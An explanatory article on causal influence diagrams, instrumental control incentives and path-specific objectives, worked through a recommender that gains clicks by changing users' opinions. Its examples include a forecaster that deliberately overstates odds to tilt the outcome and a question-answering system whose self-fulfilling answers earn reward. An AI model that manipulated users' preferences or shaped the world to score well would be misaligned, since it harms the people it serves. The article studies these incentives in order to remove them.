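# Causal influence diagrams and path-specific objectives: choosing what an agent holds fixed

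## Background: optimising a goal while ignoring some of one's influence

In computer science and decision theory, an *agent* is anything that picks actions to score well on an objective, such as a chess program, a firm, or the software that chooses posts for a website. Designers usually want every effect of an action to count towards the score, but an agent can sometimes raise its score by changing something they would rather it left alone, such as the tastes of the people it serves. A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of how a decision affects the quantities that make up the score, and researchers use it to find the variables that an agent gains from influencing. A *path-specific objective* is a score that counts only the effects that travel along chosen paths through such a graph. An agent with this objective treats some variables, its *held-fixed variables*, as if its actions could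 not change them, even if they can, and someone has to choose which variables these are.

### Cats and pandas

Koen Holtman, who has designed agents of this sort, illustrated the problem in a comment on Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives*, with an example simplified here to two plans. A website offers a visitor five links, one after another, and the visitor leaves at the first link they do not click. A recommender chooses the links, and its score is the number of clicks. Visitors click a cat link with probability 0.5. They click a panda link with probability 0.4, but one panda click changes their opinion of pandas, and they click every panda link after that. The recommender must commit in advance to five cat links or five panda links.

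$$\text{cats: } 0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97 \qquad\qquad \text{pandas: } 0.4 \times 5 = 2.0$$

Under the panda plan, six in ten visitors leave at once and the other four click everything. The plan scores twice as high as showing cats, even though visitors arrive preferring cats, but it would score lower if their opinions didn't change.

Few people would mind if a recommender got more clicks by making a few more users like pandas, but the same behaviour is more worrying with partisan news or gambling tips. Armstrong and Gorman observe that an amoral company might be quite content with a recommender that changes opinions to get clicks, while its users would object strongly.

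Real feeds sometimes change opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random. Nearly 5,000 people finished. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Moving people off the algorithm had no comparable effect, perhaps because they kept following the accounts it had led them to. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, also found no political effect. The experiment on X leaves open whether the changed opinions *caused* any of the added engagement,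 which is the effect that makes the panda plan win.

Scoring the recommender on opinions as well as clicks, with a penalty for bad changes, would require someone to specify which opinions about pandas or immigration are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call that task unenviable and propose to avoid it. They train the agent so that it has nothing to gain from moving opinions in any direction, which they call removing its instrumental control incentive. The agent does not choose links in order to change opinions, but it may still change them by accident, because it is not trained to keep them as they are. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, cites path-specific objectives as the existing way to remove an unwanted path from what an agent optimises.

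### Partial agency

Abram Demski named the general phenomenon in *Partial Agency* (2019). A partial agent optimises through some of its channels of influence and ignores others, whereas a full agent would use them all. Demski's examples come from outside recommender design. One is that when our beliefs and the world disagree, we change the beliefs rather than the world.

A forecaster paid for accuracy can match the forecast to the world, or can use the forecast to make the world easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out the difference for a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With illustrative numbers in its formula, the forecaster announces that heads has probability $0.5 + \theta$, and the coin then lands heads with probability $0.7 + 0.2\theta$, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely. The forecaster's penalty is the squared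 error.

A forecaster who treats the coin's bias as fixed, and keeps revising the forecast to match it, settles at $\theta = 0.25$, where the forecast is 0.75 and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. A forecaster who optimises through both channels picks $\theta = 1/3$, where the forecast is 0.83 but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. This forecaster deliberately overstates the chance of heads because doing so makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the expected penalty from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

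Perdomo and colleagues express both solutions with one function of two arguments. Let $R(\theta, \theta')$ be the expected penalty when $\theta$ has shaped the world and $\theta'$ makes the predictions. The honest forecaster's solution is *performatively stable*, the manipulative one *performatively optimal*:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta'} R(\theta_{\text{stable}}, \theta') \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta} R(\theta, \theta)$$

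Stability means optimising one argument while treating the other as given, and then requiring the two to agree. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes stable models as the fixed points of ordinary retraining, in which each new model learns from data that earlier models influenced, and gives recommender systems as an example.

Demski finds the same form in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so $a^* = \arg\max_a f(a, a^*)$. The first argument is what the player does, and the second is what the other players know about the player's strategy and how they act on it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. In the symmetric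 equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in ten and expects −0.1. A driver whom everyone knows to go straight every time gets 1, because the other driver swerves. The equilibrium driver misses this payoff by optimising $f(a, a^*)$ over its first argument only, instead of optimising $f(a, a)$. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) connects the two examples. If the world's reaction to a forecast is a best response, the stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium and the optimal model to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the reply.

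Newcomb's problem, from decision theory, is a more contentious case. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An open box holds a thousand dollars. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is in the closed box and both together always hold a thousand dollars more than the closed box alone. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for, and recommends taking only the closed box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take one box average $990,000 and players who take both average $11,000. Demski classes causal decision theory as the more partial of the two, because it leaves out a connection that evidential decision theory treats as legitimate influence.

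Demski's list also includes respecting an off button and not manipulating people. He suspects that ordinary training produces partial agents by default. He also thinks the concept of partial agency is "probably confused", and concedes that it might be odd to call an agent partial merely because it cares little about the distant future.

The differences between the examples matter more here than the confusion. Hardly anyone wants the forecaster who tilts the coin, but the equilibrium driver gives up a real gain, and philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades. We can therefore infer very little from an agent being partial about whether it ignores the right things. That depends on which channel it ignores, and the examples so far have identified channels only loosely, as "what the others expect" or "the visitor's opinion".

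### The example as a causal model

Causal models describe the channels precisely. A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another when the first is a direct cause of the second, and following the arrows never leads back to the start. A *structural causal model* also specifies how each variable is determined. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the variables of interest, a noise term and a function for each variable, and a probability distribution under which the noise terms are independent. Each function computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and its own noise, $V = f^V(\text{parents of } V, \varepsilon^V)$. The noise terms are the only source of randomness, so their values determine the values of all the variables.

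The panda example needs four variables.

| Variable | Meaning | How the model computes it |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | the plan | the recommender sets it to cats or pandas |
| $C$ | click on the first link | yes if $\varepsilon^C$, a random number between 0 and 1, is below 0.5 (cats) or 0.4 (pandas) |
| $O$ | opinion of pandas after the first link | *fond* if $D$ is pandas and $C$ is yes; otherwise *unchanged* |
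| $U$ | total clicks | 0 if $C$ is no; otherwise 1 plus the further clicks before the first refusal |

For each of the four later links, $\varepsilon^U$ contains another random number between 0 and 1. The visitor clicks a cat if the number is below 0.5 and a panda if it is below 0.4, but if $O$ is *fond*, the visitor clicks a panda whatever the number. The plan therefore affects the total $U$ in three ways. It affects $U$ directly, because cats and pandas differ in appeal, through the first click, because a visitor who has left cannot click again, and through the opinion $O$.

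An *intervention*, written $do(D = \text{pandas})$, replaces whatever normally determines a variable with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. The value that $U$ takes in the altered model is a *potential response*, written $U_{\text{pandas}}$. In the opening comparison, $U_{\text{cats}}$ averages 0.97 and $U_{\text{pandas}}$ averages 2.0. Interventions can apply to any variable. For example, $do(O = \text{unchanged})$ discards the function for $O$, so no visitor becomes fond of pandas, whatever they have clicked. The panda plan then yields $0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots + 0.4^5$, or about 0.66 clicks.

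Because the noise stays fixed when the plan changes, we can also use the model to work out what a single visitor would do under different plans. Suppose a visitor's random number is 0.3 at the first link and 0.7 at the second. This visitor would click the first link, become fond of pandas and click all five if offered pandas, but would click once and leave if offered cats.

A *nested counterfactual* combines two such runs. It is the value an outcome would take if one variable were set to what it would have been under a different action. The one that matters for the recommender is

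$$U_{\text{pandas},\, O_{\text{cats}}}$$

that is, the clicks on five pandas from a visitor whose opinion is whatever it would have been after a cat. To compute it, run the model with cats and note the value of $O$. Then run it again, on the same noise, with the plan set to pandas and $O$ set to the noted value. The visitor above, offered a cat first, would have kept the old opinion. With that opinion the visitor clicks the first panda, refuses the next and leaves, for a total of 1 where the real panda plan would have had 5.

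Averaged over visitors, this nested counterfactual is 0.66, the same as under $do(O = \text{unchanged})$, but only because cats never alter anybody's opinion of pandas in this model. Suppose instead that one visitor in ten becomes fond of pandas after the first link whatever it showed, perhaps because a friend has just sent a video. The nested counterfactual leaves those visitors fond, since they would have been fond after seeing cats too, and averages 0.79. The plain intervention sets their opinion to unchanged and still gives 0.66. Judea Pearl drew this distinction in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), using the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and whom the drug helps only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has no effect if aspirin is held at zero, the level it would have had without the drug, but works if aspirin is fixed at some positive dose. Pearl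 calls the first quantity a *natural* direct effect and the second a *controlled* one.

### What "principled" could mean

Either way, the pandas now earn less than the cats' 0.97, so a recommender scored this way would behave as its users might wish. But nothing in the mathematics requires us to choose $O$, since we can write the same nested counterfactual for $C$ or any other variable added to the graph. The question is whether causal influence diagrams and path-specific objectives give a reason for holding some variables fixed and not others, or whether the choice is just as arbitrary as before and is only made earlier, when somebody draws the diagram. Calling such a choice principled could mean that it is determinate, justified or robust, and a choice can have one of these properties without the others.

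It is *determinate* if any competent modeller would hold the same set of variables fixed. Suppose the designer asks for the visitor's opinion to be held fixed. One modeller draws $O$ as above. Another notes that a visitor who clicks a panda link also learns that this site's panda posts are good, and so draws that knowledge and the liking as separate variables and holds only the liking fixed. Neither has made a mistake. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three sources for a causal diagram, which are a standard template, an algorithm that learns the structure, and prior knowledge, which varies between modellers. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl use structural models to define when one event causes another. They hope for good guidelines on choosing a model, but think the choice is ultimately subjective and depends partly on what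 the model is for.

A choice is *justified* if a fact about the world or a moral reason supports it. The honest forecaster's choice is easy to justify, since people consult a forecast to learn about the coin. For opinions, Farquhar and colleagues give a different kind of reason: it is hard to say which opinions an agent should promote, and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately. They call parts of the world with both features *delicate*. Modellers can agree on what a choice means even when nothing justifies it. Every modeller knows what a click is, for example, but an instruction to hold clicks fixed is useless because all plans then score the same. Conversely, there is strong moral support for an instruction not to manipulate people's preferences, but two careful modellers can still disagree about what counts as a preference.

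Last, a choice is *robust* if a harmless redescription of the situation does not change what the agent does. This is already a problem in the panda example. Suppose we delete $O$ and write its effect straight into the function for $U$, so that a visitor who clicked the first panda link simply clicks the rest. The shorter model gives the same results as the longer one for every visitor under both plans, so the averages are still 0.97 and 2.0. But it has no variable for the visitor's opinion, so the 0.66 can't be calculated. A recommender told to hold the opinion fixed now has nothing to hold fixed, and goes back to recommending pandas. One could reply that deleting $O$ was not harmless, because the shorter model has lost a fact about the visitor, but then somebody must say which redescriptions are harmless.

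Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock took up a version of that problem in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), which asks which events caused a given outcome. In their model of a forest fire, lightning and a lit match each lead to the fire by a separate path, and adding variables along either path makes no difference. In their other example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. A model with only the two throws and the shattering is inadequate. Adding variables for whether each rock hits creates a new path, because Suzy's hit prevents Billy's. They suggest that added variables don't affect causal verdicts unless they change the shape of the graph in this way, but they leave the exact conditions to future work. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), Halpern still stressed how sensitive such verdicts can be to the choice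 of variables. These results concern verdicts about causes rather than the behaviour of agents, but the objective of a recommender that ignores its effect on opinion is defined using the same kind of graph.

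## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal influence diagram

The graph of the panda example has a node for the plan and a node for total clicks, but it doesn't mark the plan as the recommender's choice or the clicks as its goal. Decision analysts began adding such marks to graphs in the 1970s, and their *influence diagrams* helped people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues instead use the diagrams to predict what a system will do if it has learned to score well on an objective.

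### The diagram and the model behind it

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph whose nodes fall into three groups. *Decision nodes* stand for the agent's choices. *Utility nodes* stand for the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises, and no arrows lead out of them. All other nodes are ordinary variables. In the panda example, the plan $D$ is a decision node, total clicks $U$ is a utility node, and the first click $C$ and the opinion $O$ are ordinary variables. The diagram has six arrows:

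$$D \to C \qquad D \to O \qquad D \to U \qquad C \to O \qquad C \to U \qquad O \to U$$

An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. No arrow leads into $D$, because the recommender commits to a plan before it learns anything about the visitor.

The diagram contains no numbers. A *structural causal influence model* adds them. Everitt and colleagues write it as $\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram. The noise terms $\mathcal{E}$, functions $F$ and distribution $P$ are defined as in a structural causal model, except that $F$ contains no function for a decision. The panda model fits this description because it has functions for $C$, $O$ and $U$ but none for $D$, which the recommender chooses.

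A *policy* $\pi$ supplies the missing function, which computes the decision from what the agent knows and from the decision's noise term, which lets the agent choose at random. Adding the policy gives every variable a function, so the result is an ordinary structural causal model, $\mathcal{M}_\pi$, in which interventions and nested counterfactuals work as before. For example, a policy of tossing a fair coin to choose between the two plans gets 1.48 clicks on average. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy does better on average, and the only optimal policy here is to show pandas every time.

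*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends these models by adding constraints on decisions, such as a consumer's inability to spend more than they have, and inputs with no stated probability distribution. Economists can then build a large model by joining smaller ones.

### What the arrows mean

An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means that the function for $Y$ takes $X$ as an input. If we change $X$ and leave the noise and the other direct causes of $Y$ alone, $Y$ may change. Everitt and colleagues draw the diagram first and accept any functions that are consistent with it, so their arrows allow an effect but don't guarantee one. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) starts from the functions and draws an arrow only where a function actually depends on the variable.

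A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it rules out a direct effect for every visitor and every value of the other variables. The panda diagram has all the arrows four nodes in this order can have, so it rules out very little. Suppose we add a node $A$ for the visitor's opinion of pandas on arrival, with arrows to $C$ and $O$. No arrow runs from $D$ to $A$, since the links cannot change the opinion a visitor arrived with. No arrow runs from $A$ to $U$ either, which means the arrival opinion affects the total only through the first click and the later opinion.

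The independence of the noise terms is also an assumption. If some visitors arrive in the mood to click on anything, that mood makes the first click and all later ones more likely. The modeller must then draw the mood as a node with arrows to both $C$ and $U$.

Decision analysts usually needed less than this, because many of their diagrams had to be causal only downstream of the decisions. Two such diagrams can fit the same data but imply different incentives for the agent to influence things. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues report that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model. A modeller who has only data on what visitors saw and clicked therefore needs causal knowledge from another source.

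### The instrumental control incentive

Does the recommender gain anything from its influence on opinion? To find out, take an optimal policy and compare its utility with what the same policy would earn if the opinion took the value it would have had under some other decision. In general, let $\mathcal{U}$ be the sum of the utility nodes, and let $\text{pa}^D$ be whatever the agent has observed. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $W$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

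$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{W_d} \mid \text{pa}^D\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \text{pa}^D\,] \qquad \text{for some decision } d.$$

The words "for some decision" come from *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), where the definition first appeared. Later versions leave them implicit.

The recommender has one optimal policy and observes nothing. Let $W$ be the opinion $O$, and let $d$ be the cat plan. The left-hand side is then the average of the nested counterfactual $U_{\text{pandas},\, O_{\text{cats}}}$, which is 0.66 clicks. This differs from the 2.0 clicks the panda plan actually gets, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

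Pearl's name for an effect that reaches the outcome through a chosen variable is a natural *indirect* effect. With it we can split up the advantage of pandas over cats, which is 1.03 clicks:

$$\underbrace{2.0 - 0.97}_{\text{whole advantage, } 1.03} \;=\; \underbrace{(0.66 - 0.97)}_{\text{routes that bypass opinion, } -0.31} \;+\; \underbrace{(2.0 - 0.66)}_{\text{through opinion, } +1.34}$$

The panda plan loses on every route except the one through opinion, and wins overall only because of that route.

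Now suppose the recommender shows pandas, but the first click happens whenever the visitor would have clicked a cat. Half of the visitors now click, become fond of pandas and click everything, so the average is $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$. That also differs from 2.0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the first click as well, even though the recommender's actual influence on it *lowers* the average by half a click per visitor. Everitt and colleagues interpret the definition by imagining that the agent could choose its influence on one variable separately from its influence on everything else, and asking whether that choice would matter. It would matter here, because the agent would do best by influencing the first click as if it showed cats and everything else as if it showed pandas. The word "incentive" is a little misleading, because it covers influence that lowers the agent's score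 as well as influence that raises it.

Designers want the recommender to seek clicks, including the first one, but not changes of opinion. The definition treats both variables alike. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues get the same result for a similar recommender, with incentives on both the clicks and the influenced opinions. Only one of these incentives is a problem, because of what the designers prefer. An incentive analysis can list candidates for holding fixed, but the reason for choosing opinion has to come from outside the analysis.

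### Finding incentives without the numbers

Often a designer knows roughly what affects what but has no idea of the probabilities. The main theorem about these incentives is useful in that position, because it needs only the diagram:

> A diagram with one decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive on $W$ if and only if some directed path leads from $D$ through $W$ to a utility node.

A diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it. The panda diagram admits an incentive on the later opinion $O$ because it contains the path $D \to O \to U$. No path leads from $D$ to the arrival opinion $A$, so there is no incentive on $A$, whatever the functions are.

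For the first half of the proof, suppose that no such path exists. Then either no path leads from $D$ to $W$, or no path leads from $W$ to any utility node. If $D$ does not lead to $W$, a different decision would leave $W$ as it was, so setting $W$ to its value under $d$ changes nothing. If $W$ does not lead to a utility node, setting $W$ to any value leaves the utility unchanged. In both cases $\mathcal{U}_{W_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every value of the noise $\varepsilon$, so the two utilities have the same average under any policy, and there is no incentive.

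For the second half, suppose that a path does exist. We need only one model with an incentive. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set every other variable to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1. Now set $W$ to 0, the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0. The later variables on the path copy that 0, so the utility falls from 1 to 0.

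The second half shows that an incentive is possible, but whether it is present depends on the functions. Suppose we keep the panda diagram but have visitors click cats with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. The cat plan now gets an average of 2.69 clicks, compared with 2.0 for the panda plan. If we give these visitors the opinions they would have had after seeing a panda, 40% of them are fond of pandas, but they click cats just as often. The average is still 2.69, so the incentive is gone even though the diagram has the same arrows.

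A small change in the probabilities brings the incentive back. If visitors who are fond of pandas click on later cats with probability 0.801 instead of 0.8, the two averages differ by about 0.003 clicks. That satisfies the definition, even though the optimal plan shows only cats and changes nobody's opinion. Carey lists this among the limits of graphical criteria, which don't show how strong an incentive is. He adds that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the diagram admits one.

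The requirement that the averages differ for *every* optimal policy also has an odd consequence when the two plans tie, as they do if visitors click cats with a probability of about 0.71. There is no incentive under the cat plan, so the model has none by this definition, yet the recommender could just as well choose pandas and benefit from changing opinions. These results all concern optimal policies, and a badly trained recommender might never discover the panda plan. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly, on the assumption that an agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

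The theorem is thus much more useful for ruling incentives out than for showing that they are possible. A designer who removes every path from the decision through opinion to the utility removes the incentive for all visitors, without measuring anything about them. Carey also describes cases where the theorem is little help. The designer may know too little to draw the diagram, or may have so much experimental data that calculating the effects directly is easier. Sometimes no single diagram fits, because which variables exist depends on what happened earlier.

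### Value of control

Decision analysts already had a concept for the variables that an agent would gain from controlling. A variable has positive *value of control* if the agent could raise its expected utility by choosing that variable's function as well as its own policy:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}\,] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\, g^W} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}_{g^W}\,]$$

Here $g^W$ is the new function for $W$, which may use only the direct causes and noise that the old function used. In Carey's example, a player wins 1 for correctly guessing how an unseen fair coin landed. The player expects to win 0.5, but could win every time by setting the coin to heads, so the value of control of the coin is 0.5. There is no instrumental control incentive on the coin, because the guess cannot affect how it landed.

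To compare the two concepts, suppose that everyone in the panda model arrives with the ordinary opinion of pandas, as before, but that anyone who did arrive fond of them would click every panda link.

| Variable | Clicks under the panda plan if the variable took its value under cats | Instrumental control incentive | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on arrival, $A$ | 2.0 | no | 3.0 |
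| First click, $C$ | 2.5 | yes | 3.0 |
| Opinion after the first link, $O$ | 0.66 | yes | 0 |

A recommender that could set the arrival opinion would make every visitor arrive fond of pandas and get five clicks from each instead of two. But the links it shows can't change that opinion, because visitors already hold it when they arrive.

The zero in the last row is more surprising. Direct control of the later opinion would not help the recommender, because the panda plan already makes everyone who clicks the first link fond of pandas, and those who do not click have left. So the value of control is zero for the variable through which the panda plan gets its advantage.

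A variable in a causal influence diagram meets the criterion for value of control if a directed path runs from it to a utility node after we delete any arrows into the decision from observations that an optimal policy can ignore. Every variable that meets the criterion for an instrumental control incentive also meets this one, so at the level of diagrams the incentive looks like value of control restricted to what the agent can influence. In a particular model, however, either can be present without the other, and the diagram alone does not reveal this.

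### How the definitions changed

In the first version of the theory, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) said that an agent has an *intervention incentive* on a variable if the variable's value of control is positive. Their example is a system that recommends how many calories to eat, using the step count from a fitness tracker. The system would gain from controlling the user's physical activity, which affects fitness directly, and from better tracker firmware, since a more accurate step count would improve its recommendations. It would gain nothing from a better estimate of walking distance, because the tracker calculates that estimate from the step count, which the system already has.

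This definition doesn't require the system to be able to update the firmware. If the variable was downstream of the decision, Everitt and colleagues took the incentive to mean that the agent might pursue control of it as an instrumental goal, a means to its final goal. If it was not downstream, the agent could do nothing about it, just as we might want weaker gravity but can't change it. They still considered such cases because a diagram might be wrong about what an agent can influence. For example, people have made the game Super Mario run arbitrary code by pressing the right sequence of buttons, an influence few designers would have included in a diagram.

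Everitt and colleagues' main application is a question-answering system that is rewarded for accuracy. Like the forecaster who tilts the coin, the system may gain from giving answers that come true because people act on them. Armstrong's proposed remedy is to toss a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system is rewarded for accuracy. The concept of an intervention incentive is awkward here, because the system would still gain from controlling the world on tails. It therefore has an intervention incentive, and Everitt and colleagues had to add that it lacks the means to act on it. An instrumental control incentive requires a complete path from the answer through the world to the reward. The remedy breaks the link from the world to the reward on heads and the link from the answer to the world on tails,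 so the system has no instrumental control incentive in either case.

In 2020, Carey and colleagues objected that intervention incentives include events that an agent cannot bring about. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. They replaced the definition with the comparison of $\mathcal{U}_{W_d}$ and $\mathcal{U}$, and called the new concept a *control incentive*. This required a different underlying model. The 2019 models gave only a probability for each variable given its direct causes, but a nested counterfactual needs functions and noise so that we can follow one visitor through two plans. *Agent Incentives* (2021) added the word "instrumental" to the name and reinstated value of control as a separate concept with its own complete criterion.

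The 2020 objection was that the old concept identified too many incentives. The panda model shows that it could also miss some, since the value of controlling opinion in that model is zero.

Carey and colleagues also changed the part of the theory about what an agent takes into account. The 2019 paper gave an agent an *observation incentive* on any variable that it would gain from knowing, so a pilot had one on altitude even if the altimeter was broken. They replaced this with a *response incentive*, which exists on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing that variable would sometimes change the agent's decision. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attended, the school affects the quality of their education, and that affects their grades. Gender affects nothing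 in this invented population. The predictor has a response incentive on race, even though race is not one of its inputs, but has none on gender, which is an input. A response incentive on race means that every optimal predictor is unfair in one well-known sense, but designers would want a response incentive on a shutdown button.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2025) is the most recent version of the theory. It revises the 2020 paper, and its material forms a chapter of Carey's thesis. It adds definitions of intent and of impact, which includes side effects, and extends the instrumental control incentive from single variables to sets of variables.

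The extension to sets matters when choosing which variables to hold fixed. In the earlier example, the modeller split the visitor's opinion into a liking for pandas and the knowledge that this site's panda posts are good. Suppose the first panda click produces both, and either is enough to make the visitor click every later panda. If we set only one of them to its value under cats, the other remains, and the panda plan still earns 2.0. By the 2021 definition, there is then no instrumental control incentive on either variable, even though the plan works entirely by changing visitors' minds. If we set both at once, the average falls to 0.66, so there is an incentive on the pair by the definition for sets.

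Someone still has to think of testing the two variables together. The graphical criterion avoids this problem because it admits an incentive on both variables, since each lies on a path from the plan to the clicks. But if a designer holds only the liking fixed, perhaps because it sounds more like a preference, the recommender will keep showing pandas.

### More than one decision

So far the recommender has made a single decision, a plan for all five links. Many situations fit this form, since we can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision. But the incentives behind one step of a longer process may depend on what the agent does at the other steps.

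Carey's example is a combination lock that opens at 9, 9. The agent chooses the first digit $D$ and the second digit $D'$, the lock stores them as $S$ and $S'$, and the utility is 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. If the first digit is 9, the second digit decides whether the lock opens, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $S'$ for the second decision. If the first digit is 8, the agent can no longer open the lock, so it has no incentive on $S'$.

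To define incentives at one decision, Carey fixes the policy for all the other decisions and applies the single-decision definition to what is left. The result depends on which policies we consider for the other decisions. We can consider only optimal policies, which makes sense for a fully trained agent, or all policies, which makes sense for an agent that is still learning. We can also require the incentive to appear under all of the policies considered or under at least one. These options give four versions of the concept, and each version in this list implies the next:

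1. The incentive appears under all policies.
2. It appears under all optimal policies.
3. It appears under at least one optimal policy.
4. It appears under at least one policy.

The lock example has an incentive of the second type but not of the first. The only optimal policy chooses 9 both times, but the incentive disappears under a policy that starts with 8. The incentive also grows as the agent learns the first digit. If an untrained agent picks the first digit at random, the right second digit raises the chance of opening the lock from 0 to 0.1. Once the agent has learned the first digit, the right second digit raises the chance from 0 to 1.

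A recommender that chooses its links one at a time is in a similar position. Using the first link to make a visitor fond of pandas gains it a great deal if the later links will all be pandas, but nothing if they will all be cats. An incentive to change opinions can therefore appear or grow during training as the recommender learns to use the changed opinions, so a test early in training could miss it.

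The graphical criterion still works in one direction. If we treat every decision except one as an ordinary variable, and no directed path leads from the remaining decision through $W$ to a utility node, then none of the four versions of the incentive exists on $W$ for that decision.

This guarantee holds when one agent makes several decisions, but not when several agents know one another's policies. Carey points out that if another player observes an agent's policy and responds to it, the two policies can influence each other along paths missing from the diagram. In the game of chicken, for example, the drivers choose at the same moment, so no arrow leads from one driver's choice to the other's. A diagram drawn for the first driver therefore has no path through the second driver's choice, and by the criterion the first driver has no incentive to influence that choice. But if the second driver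 knows that the first always goes straight, the second will swerve, which benefits the first.

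## Path-specific objectives: leaving chosen causal routes out of the goal

An incentive analysis can show that a recommender gains from changing its visitors' opinions, but to remove that incentive, the designer has to change how the recommender is scored. Path-specific objectives do this using a quantity that Pearl defined in 2001 for a different purpose.

### Pearl's path-specific effect

Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. The manufacturer is considering removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work. To find out, it needs to know what would happen if the drug stopped causing headaches and everything else went on as before. In the causal graph, that means switching off the arrow from the drug to headaches and leaving the headache variable free to vary. Pearl points out that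 setting headaches to zero in the model gives the wrong answer, because people also get headaches for other reasons.

A *path-specific effect* answers questions of this kind. To calculate one, we need a causal model, a new action $a$, a reference action $\bar a$, and a choice of arrows to keep, which form a subgraph $G'$. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the model under $\bar a$ and note the value of every variable.
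2. Run it again on the same noise, with the action set to $a$. Each function takes its inputs along the kept arrows from this new run, and its inputs along all other arrows from the notes.
3. Subtract the outcome of the first run from the outcome of the second.

In symbols, the second run replaces the function for each variable $V$ with

$$f^V_{G'} = f^V\big(\text{pa}^V(G'),\; \text{pa}^V(\text{other})_{\bar a},\; \varepsilon^V\big)$$

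where $\text{pa}^V(G')$ are the direct causes of $V$ along kept arrows, and $\text{pa}^V(\text{other})_{\bar a}$ are its remaining direct causes at the values they would have had under $\bar a$.

In Pearl's example, an action $X$ has arrows to $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ has arrows to $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ has an arrow to $Y$. To put numbers on it, let $Z = X$, $W = X + Z$ and $Y = Z + W$, and compare $X = 1$ with the reference $X = 0$. Under the reference every variable is 0. Under the new action $Y$ is 3, so the whole effect is 3. To find how much of it travels along the route $X \to Z \to W \to Y$, keep those three arrows and feed the other two their reference values:

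$$Z = 1 \qquad\qquad W = 0 + 1 = 1 \qquad\qquad Y = 0 + 1 = 1$$

The route accounts for 1 of the 3. The calculation uses $Z = 1$ in the function for $W$ and $Z = 0$ in the function for $Y$, so no intervention that sets $Z$ to a single value could give the same result.

The same thing happens in the panda example if we want to include every effect of the plan except those that pass through opinion. Suppose a visitor's random number at the first link is 0.45, so they would click a cat but not a panda. When we score the panda plan against the cat plan, we compute total clicks with this visitor's first click set to "no", as happens with pandas, but compute opinion with it set to "yes", as would have happened with cats.

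### Turning the effect into an objective

The drug manufacturer may actually remove the arrow by reformulating the drug, and the path-specific effect then predicts the result. Medical statisticians have also used such effects to choose actions. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) considers HIV treatment, where a drug works partly through its chemistry and partly through how faithfully patients take it. It seeks the rule for assigning drugs that maximises the chemical effect with adherence held at a reference level. Such a rule is useful to a clinic that can bring its patients' adherence to that level.

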